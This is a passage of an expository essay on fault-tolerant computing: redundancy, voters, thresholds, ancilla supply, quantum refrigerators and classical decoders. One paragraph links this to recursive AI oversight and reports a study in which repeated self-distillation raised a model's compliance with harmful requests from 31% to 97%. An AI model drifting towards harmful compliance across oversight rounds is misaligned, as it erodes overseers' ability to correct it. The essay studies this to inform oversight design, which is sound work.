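# The parts that fault-tolerant systems must be able to trust, and what could fill their role in AI oversight

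## What does a fault-tolerant design do, and which of its parts must work?

Fault tolerance is a system's ability to keep working correctly while some of its components fail. Aircraft controls and data centres depend on it. Designers usually achieve it through redundancy, installing more parts than the job needs and arranging them so that the sound ones outweigh the faulty ones. *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata* (Gács, 1986) considers machines of any size built from a few kinds of elementary component, each of which errs at some rate that does not shrink as the machine grows. Under certain conditions, such a machine can run for any length of time without its errors accumulating. Each known scheme protects most of the machine, but relies on some part of it, or some supply it draws on, being free of errors.

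A fault occurs when a component breaks its rule, such as when a logic gate outputs 0 when it should output 1. Most of the theory concerns temporary faults. In Gács's model, a component breaks its rule for one step and then follows it again until the next fault. Gács admits that permanent faults may matter more in practice, but theorists had not treated them with the same generality.

Even rare faults ruin a long computation if nothing removes their effects. John von Neumann's 1952 lectures, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (printed in 1956), give a small example. A component is meant to hold a single bit indefinitely by feeding its output back into its input, but it flips the bit with probability ε at each cycle. After s cycles, the chance that the bit is still right is ½ + ½(1−2ε)ˢ. With ε at 1%, that chance is 57% after 100 cycles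 and almost exactly 50% after 500. An accuracy of 50% is the worst possible, because the output then carries no information about the original bit, while an output that was always wrong could be inverted to recover it.

### Who counts the votes?

The simplest remedy is to build three copies of a circuit, give them the same input, and accept the answer that at least two of them return. Suppose each copy errs with probability ε, independently of the others. The vote is wrong when exactly two copies err, which has probability 3ε²(1−ε), or when all three do, which has probability ε³, for a total of 3ε²−2ε³. If ε is 1%, the vote fails about once in 3,400 runs, compared with once in 100 for a single copy.

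That sum takes two things for granted. One is independence: three copies with the same design flaw fail together, and the vote gains nothing. The other is that something counts the votes without error. But the voter is a component too. If it reports the opposite of the true majority with probability ε, and each copy errs with probability η, then the output is wrong with probability

ε + (1−2ε)(3η²−2η³).

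If three copies of a circuit and the voter each fail 1% of the time, the output fails about 1.03% of the time, which is very slightly worse than using one circuit. A voter does help when the copies are much less reliable than it is. With copies that fail 10% of the time, the output fails 3.7% of the time. But the output can't fail less often than the voter does. Von Neumann states the general point that some single component produces the final output, and the whole cannot be more reliable than that component. Adding a second voter to check the first would not remove this limit, because the output would then depend on the second voter.

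Voters are useful even when they are faulty. If the designer inserts them throughout a long computation, the error settles at about ε + 3ε² instead of drifting towards 50%, provided that ε is below one sixth. Above one sixth, even the most favourable arrangement decays into noise. The construction that von Neumann could prove works is also impractical, because it roughly triples the number of components for every step of depth in the computation. A calculation 160 steps deep would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ components.

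### Bundles of wires

In his second design, von Neumann avoided relying on the last voter by replacing the single output wire with a bundle. Each signal travels on N wires, and the proportion switched on encodes the message. In the worked case, 93% or more means "yes", 7% or less means "no", and anything in between counts as a malfunction. Each gate of the original circuit becomes a row of gates working in parallel along the bundle, so a fault in one of them spoils only one wire among thousands, and no single wire determines the message.

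The parallel gates perform the computation but degrade the signal. When two bundles jointly determine an output, their proportions of wrong wires roughly add, so two bundles with 5% of their wires wrong can produce one with about 10% wrong. A few such steps would push the signal into the undecided zone. Von Neumann therefore follows each working stage with what he calls a restoring organ. It splits every wire into three, shuffles the whole set, and passes the wires in groups of three through majority gates. The earlier formula applies again, now to a proportion of wires instead of a probability. If a fraction α of the wires is wrong going in, about 3α²−2α³ is wrong coming out, so 10% becomes 2.8%. Even if every gate in both stages fails 0.5% of the time, the bundle that goes on to the next stage has between 3% and 4% of its wires wrong, less than the 5% the example began with.

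The remaining risk is that an unusually large number of gates fail at once, and this risk falls very quickly as the bundle grows. For gates that fail 0.5% of the time, von Neumann's table gives a chance of malfunction of roughly 3% with 1,000 wires, a few in a million with 5,000, and a few in ten billion with 10,000. A computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of about 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. Von Neumann thought this impractical for the hardware of the day, and he was surely right, but in principle a large enough bundle could make a malfunction as unlikely as desired.

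The shuffle matters a great deal because it mixes good wires with bad ones, so that the good can outvote the bad. If a bundle's output returns to its input, as in a memory, and the wires aren't shuffled, each pulse comes back to the gate that sent it. The bundle then acts as thousands of separate one-bit memories, each decaying as in the first example. A particular, intricate pattern of connections does the shuffling.

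Nothing in the design protects the pattern of connections between gates. Von Neumann's connecting lines show which output goes to which input, and they transmit every signal instantly and without error. Gács points out that von Neumann had to assume the interconnection pattern was immune to errors. For a short wire the assumption is mild, because a designer can count the wire's noise as part of the noise of the gate it feeds. But these circuits do not fit into three-dimensional space with wires of bounded length, so some wires must get longer as the machine grows, and we would expect a wire's chance of failure to approach certainty as it gets longer.

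The wiring is thus a trusted part, as was the perfect voter. A trusted part is anything that a scheme's guarantee assumes to be free of faults or renewed in a known good state.

### Thresholds and repeated encoding

Von Neumann's bundles work only if the gates' fault rate is below a threshold, which he calculated to be about 1.07%. Below such a threshold, enough redundancy makes the whole system as reliable as desired. Above it, extra parts introduce more faults than they help remove, and the risk of malfunction stays above a fixed level however many wires each bundle has.

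The mechanism is easiest to see in a method from quantum computing. A quantum computer stores its data in qubits, physical systems with two basic states that can also be in a combination of both. Contact with the surroundings and imperfect gates disturb this combination, and reading the qubit directly destroys it. To repair errors, the method therefore has to locate them without reading the data.

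Preskill's *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation* starts from an ordinary seven-bit code that shows clearly how this can be done. The bits are numbered 1 to 7, and every valid string has an even number of 1s among bits 4, 5, 6 and 7, among bits 2, 3, 6 and 7, and among bits 1, 3, 5 and 7. If bit 5 flips, the first check fails, the second passes and the third fails. With a failure written as 1 and a pass as 0, the results read 101, which is 5 in binary. These results, called the syndrome, give the position of the error but reveal nothing about which valid string the block held. The physicist Andrew Steane turned this code into one that stores a single qubit in seven. His version adds a second round of checks for an error that ordinary bits do not suffer, in which the sign between the two parts of a qubit's combination of 0 and 1 is reversed. To get a syndrome, the machine lets the data interact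 with helper qubits, called ancillas, and measures those instead of the data.

Steane's code repairs any one damaged qubit in a block of seven, so the block fails only if at least two go wrong in the same round. There are 21 possible pairs, so if each qubit goes wrong with a small probability p, the block fails with a probability of about 21p². Preskill then describes what happens if each of the seven qubits is itself a block of seven, and so on down. The same formula applies at every level, with the failure rate of the level below as p. Starting from p = 1%, the failure rate falls to 0.21%, then to about 0.009%, then to about two in ten million, while the block grows from 7 qubits to 49 to 343. Starting from 10%, the first level raises the failure rate to 21%. The break-even point is p = 1/21, a little under 5%.

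Below the threshold, each added level doubles the exponent on the error but multiplies the number of qubits by only seven. One big code that corrects many errors at once generally does worse, because its checks take longer, and beyond a certain size new errors arrive faster than the machine can finish checking for the old ones.

The figure of 1/21 applies to the state of each qubit when a round of repair begins. Several gates will have contributed to that state, so the gates themselves must be far more accurate. The exact threshold and the amount of correlation between faults that a scheme can tolerate are limits separate from the question of what the scheme must trust. The general result is the quantum threshold theorem. As *Level Reduction and the Quantum Threshold Theorem* (Aliferis, 2007) states it, a noisy quantum computer can accurately and efficiently simulate any ideal one, provided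 that the noise is only weakly correlated and its strength is below a critical value.

### What the quantum schemes assume

Preskill is unusually explicit about what his threshold estimate rests on, and lists seven assumptions.

| Assumption | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Errors are random, with no systematic part | Systematic errors can add up in step; in the worst case the tolerable rate drops to about the square of the usual threshold |
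| Errors strike different qubits, at different times, independently | Several errors in one block defeat the code |
| Many gates can run at the same time | Otherwise idle qubits decay while they wait for repair |
| The error rate does not depend on the number of qubits | Otherwise adding redundancy could raise the noise it is there to fight |
| A gate can act on any pair of qubits | If only neighbours can interact, a threshold still exists but is considerably lower |
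| Fresh ancillas are always available | They carry away the disorder that errors create |
| Qubits never leave their two basic states | The machine would have to detect a qubit that did and replace it with a fresh one, which costs little |

Preskill makes an eighth assumption near the start of his text, separately from the list. It concerns classical control, the role of the ordinary computer that reads each syndrome, works out which qubit is damaged and orders the correction. Preskill assumes that this computer's gates are perfectly accurate and as fast as necessary. The justification is that ordinary computers are so much faster and more accurate than quantum hardware that their errors hardly matter.

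Most of the seven describe how the noise behaves or how the hardware is laid out, and weakening several of them only reduces the margin somewhat. Fresh ancillas are harder to do without. Random faults make the machine's state uncertain, because nobody knows in advance which qubits they will hit. Physicists measure this uncertainty as entropy. Repair moves it out of the data and into the ancillas, which after the measurement hold a random-looking record of where the errors were. An ancilla must then be reset before it can hold another record, and resetting it uses power and gives off heat. Preskill notes that the computation can in principle go on indefinitely as long as fresh ancillas keep coming. Aliferis goes further and counts an inexhaustible or endlessly refreshable supply among three necessary assumptions, along with parallel gates and the suppression of faults that hit many qubits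 together.

The trusted parts described so far are of two kinds. Ancillas are a fresh supply, meaning that the machine uses them up and must renew them. Von Neumann's wiring diagram is a fixed reference, a part that is not used up but must stay unchanged. The classical controller's program is also a fixed reference, though the controller must also execute it correctly every time. Even Gács's definition of a fault contains a fixed reference, since a component that goes back to following its rule must still have the right rule.

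Von Neumann, Gács and Preskill do not divide their assumptions into supplies and references, but the two fail in different ways. A supply can run out or arrive with errors. Longer computations need more of it, but one bad ancilla does limited harm, because a good design keeps its errors from spreading and later rounds correct them. A reference, such as the wiring diagram, can be reused at every step however long the computation runs, but a lasting change in it affects every step that follows. Repairs may then do damage too, because they follow the altered diagram. More ancillas would not fix this. The designer would need some way to notice that the diagram had changed, and something to compare it with.

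Recursive oversight, in which AI systems approved in one round help to judge those of the next, raises similar questions. It could let people start with models they can check and work up to models they can't, but it depends on a series of rounds going well. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model such a process and require every step to succeed, so if each of ten rounds has a 95% chance of success, all ten succeed only about 60% of the time. (Using a single step can be even less reliable, because the gap between the overseer and the system it oversees is then much wider.) Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, reach a similar formula for long tasks, with a guarantee that shrinks as pⁿ over n steps. They argue that trusted information has to re-enter from outside wherever errors can compound, which is close to the idea of a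 trusted part. Simple multiplication also leaves out the possibility that errors may grow from one round to the next. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, repeatedly trained models to imitate the answers they gave when they also saw a short, harmless cue. One model, Qwen3 14B, at first complied with 31% of the harmful requests in a standard test, and with 97% after training with the cue "Excellent". The experiment involved no overseers, but it resembled recursive oversight in that each round's model was used in the next round, as the teacher.

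## Why does error correction need a steady supply of fresh parts?

Error correction moves entropy out of the data and into the ancillas, much as a refrigerator moves heat out of food and into the room. Ben-Or, Gottesman and Hassidim (2013), in *Quantum Refrigerator*, use this comparison to explain why the ancillas have to be fresh. An ancilla can take up entropy only if it is cold, meaning that its own state is nearly certain. One prepared at the start and stored will usually not stay cold, because noise affects it while it waits. Ng and Preskill (2008), in *Fault-tolerant quantum computation versus Gaussian noise*, agree with Aliferis that the threshold theorem fails unless the machine can replace used qubits with fresh ones.

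A machine that can repair its data might also be able to clean its own ancillas, so the fresh qubits may not have to come from outside. That depends on what information its gates can discard.

### A vote that throws nothing away

Cleaning a bit means setting it to a known value, such as 0, whatever its value was before. A reversible gate can't do this, because it never turns two different inputs into the same output. Quantum gates are reversible, apart from special operations such as measurements and resets.

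A majority vote shows the difficulty. An ordinary majority gate takes in three bits and outputs one. *Limitations of Noisy Reversible Computation* (Aharonov, Ben-Or and colleagues, 1996) uses a reversible version with three outputs, which swaps 011 with 100 and leaves the other six patterns unchanged. The first output is then always the majority of the three inputs, and the other two are in effect a syndrome, a record of which copy, if any, disagreed. If the right value is 0, these two outputs are 00 when all three copies agree, 01 when the third copy is wrong, 10 when the second is, and 11 when the first is.

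Suppose noise flips each of three copies of a 0 with a probability of 10%. Each copy then carries 0.47 bits of entropy, for a total of 1.41 bits. After the vote, the first output is wrong 2.8% of the time and carries 0.18 bits. The total hasn't changed, so the remaining 1.22 bits, roughly, must be in the other two outputs, which now carry more entropy than before. They can't be used in another equally reliable vote until something lowers their entropy.

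Von Neumann's circuits avoid this problem because their gates are irreversible. A majority gate has three input wires and one output wire, and the designer may split a wire whenever the circuit needs more copies. In a physical machine, the entropy the gate removes from the wires leaves as heat, and a power supply drives each new output to a definite value. His design therefore also uses a fresh supply, which is easy to overlook because it comes with every gate.

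### How fast the information disappears

Aharonov and colleagues worked out how long a machine can last if it has only reversible gates and nothing new enters after the start. Their machine has n bits. In each step it applies reversible gates, and then noise flips each bit independently with probability p. They define the machine's information as n minus its entropy, so n known bits contain n bits of information and n fair coin tosses contain none.

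The gates leave this quantity unchanged. A reversible gate relabels the possible strings without merging any of them, so the entropy and n both stay the same. This holds however the circuit is designed, even if a single gate acts on all the bits at once.

Noise always reduces the information. For one bit, write the chance that it equals 1 as (1+δ)/2, so that δ is 0 for a coin toss and 1 or −1 for a certain value. A flip with probability p changes δ to (1−2p)δ. The information in the bit is

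I = (1/ln 2) × (δ²/2 + δ⁴/12 + δ⁶/30 + …).

Every term contains δ to the second power or higher, so multiplying δ by 1−2p multiplies the information by at most (1−2p)².

Most of the rest of the proof shows that a string of n bits loses information at least as fast as a single bit does, even when the bits are strongly correlated, as they are in an error-correcting code. The proof adds up the information one bit at a time, measuring how predictable each bit is given the bits already counted. Those bits have been through the noise too, so they predict the next bit no better than their clean versions would. The single-bit bound therefore applies to each bit in turn, and after m steps at most (1−2p)²ᵐ × n bits of information are left.

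In a machine with a million bits and a flip rate of 1%, each step preserves at most 96% of the remaining information, so after 342 steps the whole machine holds less than one bit of information. After 544 steps, nobody could predict any single output bit with more than 51% accuracy. Making the machine bigger hardly helps, because squaring the number of bits, from a million to a trillion, only doubles the 342 steps to 684.

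Aharonov and colleagues prove a similar bound for quantum circuits. If noise has probability p of replacing each qubit with a random one at each step, at most a fraction 1−p of the information survives the step. When p is 1%, a million qubits hold less than one bit of information after 1,375 steps. Measuring some of the qubits during the computation doesn't raise the total, unless the machine can keep the results in a classical memory that the noise doesn't reach.

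### Spending copies

Aharonov and colleagues also give a construction showing that such machines can last almost as long as the bound allows. To run a computation of d steps, the designer starts with 3ᵈ copies of every bit. At each step the machine applies the required gate to all the good copies in parallel, sorts the results into groups of three and takes a reversible majority vote in each group. It keeps the majority outputs as the new good copies and never uses the other two thirds again, so after d steps one good copy of each bit is left.

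The votes keep the error rate from growing. Suppose each good copy is wrong with probability at most p at the start of a step. Noise adds at most p, which raises this to at most 2p. A gate with three inputs can pass on an error from any of them, which gives at most 6p, and another round of noise gives at most 7p. The vote then fails with probability at most 3(7p)² + (7p)³, which is no more than p if p is below about 0.67%. The next step therefore starts with an error rate of at most p again, but with a third as many copies.

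The copies are a fresh supply that the designer loads in advance, and the machine uses them up quickly. Running for 20 steps takes about 3.5 billion copies of each bit, and a million bits can carry just one bit through 12 steps. The proof does not rule out several hundred steps, but both figures grow only with the logarithm of the machine's size. Machines of this kind and of reasonable size can do exactly what ordinary circuits of logarithmic depth can do, which includes shallow calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

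Voting can't protect quantum data in this way, because a majority gate doesn't pick out the right state from three copies of an unknown qubit. Voting does work on qubits that are all supposed to be 0, so the quantum version of the construction uses it on the ancillas and passes the qubits it keeps to a standard error-correcting scheme.

Small changes to the model remove the limit altogether. Aharonov and colleagues list five, each of which restores the full power of an ordinary circuit. They leave the reasons to the reader, but each change seems to give the machine a source of clean bits:

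- The designer may feed in constants, such as a fixed 0, at any time. This is a fresh supply in the plainest sense.
- The inputs may arrive at any time. The inputs include a padding of 0s, so this has the same effect.
- Noise affects gates but not wires. A 0 can then wait on an idle wire for as long as necessary without decaying.
- Noise affects each wire once, however long the wire is. Waiting again costs nothing extra.
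- A one-to-one gate may have more outputs than inputs. It can then turn 0 into 00 and 1 into 11, and the additional outputs are new parts.

The limit therefore comes from three conditions combined: the gates can't discard anything, no clean parts arrive later, and the parts the machine has in stock decay.

The situation is even worse for a quantum computer whose gates connect only neighbouring qubits. In *A polynomial-time classical sampler for noisy quantum circuits from statistical mechanics*, Nelson, Rajakumar and colleagues (2026) consider qubits on a grid, with no resets and with noise that randomises each qubit with probability p after every layer of gates. They prove that beyond a depth proportional to (1/p) × log(1/p), an ordinary computer can efficiently sample from the same distribution as the quantum one. When p is 1%, that depth is about 460 layers times a constant, regardless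 of the number of qubits. Earlier proofs for general circuits applied only beyond a depth that grew with the logarithm of the number of qubits. The output need not be pure noise at this depth, but the quantum computer no longer has any advantage.

Noise adds entropy to a region of the grid in proportion to its volume, but gates between neighbours can remove entropy only across the region's boundary, which grows more slowly than the volume. Long-range gates can carry the entropy away faster and keep a small group of qubits clean, as the votes among copies do.

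### When the noise does some of the cooling

All these limits assume that noise pushes qubits towards complete randomness. Ben-Or and colleagues studied other kinds of noise, again without fresh qubits from outside. In their model the gates are perfect, and after every step each qubit independently suffers the same weak noise. They found that the time available depends on what the noise eventually does to an idle qubit.

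| Typical noise | What happens to an idle qubit | Entropy | How long n qubits can compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depolarizing | It ends up completely random | Rises until it reaches its maximum | Roughly log n steps |
| Dephasing | The states 0 and 1 survive, but combinations of them decay | Never falls | A number of steps polynomial in n |
| Amplitude damping | It relaxes towards its lowest-energy state, 0 | Can fall | A number of steps exponential in n |

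Depolarizing noise is the case that Aharonov and colleagues had already treated, and their argument carries over with little change.

Under dephasing noise, a designer can stockpile ancillas, because the noise doesn't affect qubits in state 0 and they stay clean until they are used. If a computer has a million qubits, and its error-corrected computation occupies a thousand of them and uses up to a thousand new ancillas at every step, the stock lasts at least 999 steps. More generally, a computer with n qubits can run a computation on about nᵃ of them for about nᵇ steps, provided a + b is less than 1.

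Ben-Or and colleagues also show that a stock of this kind can't last indefinitely. Entropy never falls under dephasing and can never exceed n, so a very long run must include a step where it hardly rises. But dephasing leaves the entropy almost unchanged only when the qubits are already close to a classical state, and by then the quantum data are lost. This argument rules out storing even one unknown qubit for longer than about n³ steps. The best method they knew of lasts for about n/log n steps, so the true limit could be anywhere between the two. *The Fundamental Memory Ceiling of Noisy Quantum Reservoirs* (2026) points out that an ordinary bit, stored as a plain 0 or 1, survives pure dephasing forever.

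Pure dephasing is unlikely in practice because some other noise is nearly always present, but dephasing is the main source of error in many devices. Ben-Or and colleagues expected early machines to start with a stock of ancillas and use them up. Twelve years later, the ion-trap experiment in *Demonstration of measurement-free universal fault-tolerant quantum computation* (2025) took a similar approach with a 16-ion computer, using fresh ions for as long as possible before resetting old ones.

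### The storage house and the refrigerator

The most surprising case is amplitude damping, the noise that occurs when a qubit loses energy to cold surroundings. It destroys data, but it also makes a completely random qubit slightly more likely to be 0. Ben-Or and colleagues use this effect to make fresh ancillas inside the machine. They divide the machine into the computation, a storage house and a refrigerator.

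1. The computation runs a standard error-correcting scheme and uses ancillas as if someone were supplying them from outside. It sends the used ancillas, full of entropy, to the storage house.
2. In the storage house the machine does nothing to them for a time T, while the noise acts. Each qubit drifts towards the state in which the noise would leave it if it waited forever. The drift is exponentially fast, so T needs to grow only with the logarithm of the size and length of the computation.
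3. The refrigerator takes a group of R rested qubits. They are still not clean enough to use, but they are no longer completely random either, and this leaves room to compress their disorder. A reversible circuit squeezes nearly all of it into R−1 of the qubits and leaves the remaining one almost perfectly in state 0.
4. The clean qubit goes back to the computation as an ancilla, and the R−1 dirty ones return to the storage house to rest again.

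The reversible majority vote shows how such compression is possible. Suppose the surroundings are hot, so that a rested qubit is wrongly in state 1 as much as 40% of the time. One round of voting in threes reduces this to 35%, a second to 28%, a third to 20%, and a sixth to about 0.24%. With perfect gates, 729 poor qubits therefore yield one good one. Ben-Or and colleagues stress that the scheme works at any finite temperature, although it needs a very large amount of resources as the rested state gets close to random. But it fails if the noise is too strong, because the refrigerator's own gates are also exposed to that noise and spoil the qubit faster than they can clean it.

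The refrigerator obeys the second law of thermodynamics because the surroundings carry the entropy away. The designer no longer has to trust an outside supply of clean qubits, but must know which state the noise drives idle qubits towards, because the size of the groups and the compression circuit both depend on it. If that state changed during the computation, the refrigerator would keep compressing towards the wrong target. In the terms used earlier, the design replaces a fresh supply with a fixed reference, though Ben-Or and colleagues do not describe it this way.

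Their scheme works on a flat grid of qubits with gates between neighbours, but they could not tell whether it would work along a single line, where the storage houses push the parts of the computation too far apart. Shtanko and Sharma (2024) settled this question in *Complexity of Local Quantum Circuits under Nonunital Noise* with a modified refrigerator that works in any number of dimensions, including one. It first scrambles the used ancillas with random gates, so that errors left over from the last use can't return in a correlated form. Even noise that is very nearly depolarizing can supply the cooling, as long as it has some preferred state and is weak enough. They admit that they can prove the scheme works only when the noise level is quite low.

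Physicists have also built a small refrigerator that runs on heat, although its mechanism is different. *Thermally driven quantum refrigerator autonomously resets superconducting qubit* (Aamir, Jamet Suria and colleagues, 2023) describes a qubit connected to two auxiliary circuits, one in contact with a hot source of microwave noise and the other with a cold one. Heat flowing between the two drew energy out of the qubit without external feedback. Without the refrigerator, the qubit would have been in the wrong state 2.8% of the time. The refrigerator reduced this to below about 0.03%, compared with 0.08% to 0.2% for the best existing reset methods. The experiment cooled a single qubit and didn't use it in a computation, so it demonstrates a way to supply fresh qubits but not yet a computer that runs on that supply.

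Even a machine with a refrigerator can't run forever at a fixed size. Under amplitude damping, each step carries a probability of at least pⁿ that all n qubits relax to 0 together, which erases the data. Ben-Or and colleagues expected exponential time to be the limit but couldn't prove it for every type of noise in this class. *The Fundamental Memory Ceiling of Noisy Quantum Reservoirs* cites a later proof for amplitude damping.

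### How clean, and how many?

A fresh part doesn't have to be perfect. Gottesman (2013), in *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation with Constant Overhead*, treats preparing a fresh qubit as an operation that can fail, like a gate or a measurement. Ben-Or and colleagues require each ancilla to be closer to 0 than the threshold demands, with errors independent of those in other ancillas. Their refrigerator doesn't quite meet the second condition, because qubits that have interacted remain slightly correlated, but the correlation becomes negligible if the qubits are left idle long enough.

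The guarantee therefore depends on the supply's overall error rate and on there being no common cause that spoils many ancillas at once. A supply with random errors 0.1% of the time could be good enough, but one with the same average error rate could defeat the code if it occasionally delivered a whole batch of bad qubits.

The number of fresh parts needed rises slowly with the length of the task. Under depolarizing noise, a machine can preserve an ordinary bit for T rounds by storing many copies and taking majority votes, using a number of fresh qubits per round that grows as log T. Bharti, Haug and Tanggara (2026), in *Fault-tolerant quantum computation cannot be achieved with constant spacetime overhead*, prove that the number of physical qubits needed to store a quantum state also grows as log T. They make generous assumptions: noise erases each qubit with probability p per step, the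 machine knows which qubits it has lost, and an ideal controller repairs the rest and brings in new ones. The stored state is still lost if noise erases every qubit in the same step. If p is 1% and the machine uses six qubits, this happens on average once in a trillion steps, so the risk over a billion steps is one in a thousand. Storing a qubit for that long at that risk therefore takes at least about six physical qubits at a time, and ten times as many steps would take slightly more. When a machine stores many qubits together, they can share the extra physical qubits, so the number added for each stored qubit becomes negligible.

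Laboratories have recently begun to run machines on a continuous supply of fresh parts. Bluvstein, Geim and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural mechanisms of a universal fault-tolerant quantum computer*, built a processor from up to 448 atoms held by laser beams. In one experiment they encoded data in blocks of Steane's seven-qubit code and divided the blocks into two groups. At each layer the processor transferred the encoded state from the old group to a freshly prepared one by entangling the two and measuring the old group. Most of the physical errors stayed in the old atoms, which the processor then cooled, reset and reused, drawing on a reservoir to replace any that were lost. The rate of failed checks stayed level for up to 27 layers, as expected if entropy leaves as fast as it enters. The experiment could not run for more layers because the reservoir was running out of atoms.

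Chiu, Trapp and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous operation of a coherent 3,000-qubit system*, dealt with that shortage in a separate apparatus. Two conveyor belts made of laser light bring in new clouds of atoms, from which the system prepares more than 30,000 qubits per second. A single atom survives in its trap for only about a minute, but the system kept an array of over 3,000 atoms filled for more than two hours, while more than 50 million atoms passed through it. The combined accuracy of preparing and reading a qubit was about 98%. A stored qubit kept its coherence for only about a second, and the experiment didn't include error correction, but it showed that new qubits can be supplied continuously while neighbouring qubits hold their states.

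### A supply without repairs

*Noisy Quantum Trees* (Yadavalli and Marvian, 2023) helps show how much fresh parts can do by themselves. It studies a system that has plenty of fresh ancillas but corrects no errors until the very end. A qubit starts at the root of a tree. At each branching point, it interacts with one or more new ancillas, which spreads its state over all of them. Each of the resulting qubits then travels along a noisy branch to the next level, where the process repeats.

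The classical version of the tree copies a bit b times at every level, and each copy flips with probability p on its way down. Mathematicians had already found that the leaves of an infinitely deep tree still carry information about the root if b(1−2p)² is greater than 1 and none if it is less. The same factor (1−2p)² appears in the proof by Aharonov and colleagues. Each level of noise shrinks the information along any one path by that factor, while branching multiplies the number of paths by b. With two branches at every point, the information survives if p is below 14.6%.

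Quantum states can't be copied, and the quantum tree tolerates far less noise. Yadavalli and Marvian's main example joins each qubit to a single ancilla, using a code too weak to detect every single-qubit error. They still prove that entanglement with the root survives to infinite depth if each of two kinds of error occurs with a probability below about 0.5%. Above about 8%, the entanglement certainly decays, and simulations of a tree 20 levels deep suggest that the true threshold is below 1.7%.

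Fresh parts alone can therefore stop information from disappearing, but no computer could supply enough of them for long, because the number of qubits doubles at every level. A tree of 20 levels ends in about a million leaves, and a decoder that makes no errors then has to recover the state from all of them. Even without noise, anyone holding fewer than about a thousand of those leaves would learn nothing about the original qubit. The ancillas in this model are also perfect, and the data qubits never interact with each other, so the tree carries a message but doesn't compute. The tree grows from a single qubit because it never votes, which is almost the reverse of the scheme that starts with 3ᵈ copies and reduces their number by voting.

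A machine of fixed size has to make its repairs as it goes, and for that it needs suitable gates as well as fresh qubits. Nelson, Rajakumar and Gullans (2025), in *Non-Clifford Gates are Required for Long-Term Memory*, examine circuits made only of Clifford gates, a limited family that includes most of the operations in standard error correction, such as encoding data and extracting syndromes. They allow the circuit to reset any qubit, at any moment, to any state. Even so, under depolarizing noise any two starting states become practically indistinguishable after a number of layers that grows only as the square of log n. (Yadavalli and Marvian's trees use Clifford gates too, but a tree with n leaves is only about log n levels deep.)

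These circuits can't take a majority vote, because Clifford gates can't perform one. They can expel entropy through the resets and gather evidence of where the errors are, but they can't weigh conflicting evidence and act on it. Nelson and colleagues (2025) had to exclude error-free classical processing from their model to obtain their result. Protocols that use only Clifford gates on the qubits do preserve quantum data when the machine can measure its ancillas and a reliable classical computer takes the majority vote.

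## Must the computer that directs the repairs be free of errors?

Counting votes is the simplest job that a classical computer does for a quantum one. Vasić, Savin and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum Low-Density Parity-Check Codes*, divide each cycle of error correction into three steps:

1. Syndrome measurement. The machine runs its checks, using ancillas, and gets a string of ordinary bits.
2. Decoding. A classical computer works out from this string which error most probably occurred.
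3. Recovery. The hardware reverses that error on the data qubits.

The first and third steps use quantum gates, which sometimes fail. Vasić and colleagues, like most theorists, assume that the second step never does.

Decoding is easy in Steane's seven-qubit code, where the syndrome gives the number of the damaged qubit. It is harder in larger codes, because many errors can produce the same syndrome. *Quantum error correction and fault tolerance* (2026) points out that the number of possible syndromes also grows exponentially with the number of qubits. The checks can also give wrong results, so Gottesman's 2013 scheme repeats them many times, and the decoder looks for the smallest set of faults in the qubits and checks that would explain all the results.

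### Where a classical error does its damage

Suppose qubit 5 of a block in Steane's code flips, and the syndrome is 101. The computer misreads it as 100 and orders a flip of qubit 4, which leaves two qubits wrong. In the next cycle the checks give 001, and the computer, now working correctly, orders a flip of qubit 1. Every check then passes. But with qubits 1, 4 and 5 flipped, the block holds a 1 where it used to hold a 0, and no later check can reveal the change.

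The misreading did this much harm only because a qubit was already wrong. In an undamaged block, the needless flip of qubit 4 would have been a single error, which the next cycle would have repaired. If each qubit goes wrong with probability p per cycle, and the computer identifies the wrong qubit with probability q, coinciding errors add about 7pq to the block's failure rate of 21p². With p at 0.1% and q at one in a million, that adds about 7 failures per billion cycles to the existing 21,000.

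A fault that corrupts the whole list of corrections is far more dangerous. If the computer ordered flips of qubits 1, 4 and 5 in an undamaged block, the flips would reverse the stored value in a single step. The block must therefore fail at least as often as the computer issues such orders, just as von Neumann's circuits had to fail at least as often as their last voter. Using a larger code doesn't remove this limit if the same computer still directs all the repairs.

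The computer often postpones the physical flips. It keeps a running record of due corrections, called the Pauli frame, and uses it to reinterpret later measurements. In *Real-time Surface-Code Error Correction Using an FPGA-based Neural-Network Decoder*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) store a logical correction as a change of sign in a register on a chip. One wrong bit in that register could therefore reverse the result of a calculation even if every qubit were in the right state.

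Assuming error-free classical control guarantees that the computer follows its program, but the program can still order the wrong repair. If qubits 4 and 5 both flip in the same cycle, the syndrome is 001, and a perfect computer running the standard program flips qubit 1. The three flips together corrupt the encoded information. For larger codes, finding the best correction can take too long, so designers use approximate methods. *Maximum Likelihood Decoding of Quantum Error Correction Codes* (2026) warns that these can lower the threshold unless they rarely go wrong on the syndromes that matter most.

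### What a perfect controller can't do

In *A lower bound on the space overhead of fault-tolerant quantum computation*, Fawzi, Müller-Hermes and Shayeghi (2022) examine how much a machine could gain from a perfect classical computer. Their circuits consist of layers of operations, and between layers noise affects every qubit independently. Noise doesn't affect classical bits. Classical calculations take no time, can be arbitrarily complex, and don't count towards the size of the circuit. The machine can also bring in fresh qubits at any time.

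Earlier impossibility proofs don't apply to this mixed model, because they expose every part of the machine to the same noise. Razborov, for example, considered gates with at most k inputs and noise that randomises each qubit with a probability above 1−1/k, which is 50% for gates with two inputs. After a number of layers proportional to log n, the output of n such qubits hardly depends on the input. This result doesn't hold for a machine with a noiseless memory, which can measure part of the input in the first layer, store the outcome, and output it a billion layers later. Arguments from rising entropy fail too, since fresh qubits can carry the entropy away. Many of the earlier proofs also assume strong noise, so they don't cover machines whose noise is below the threshold.

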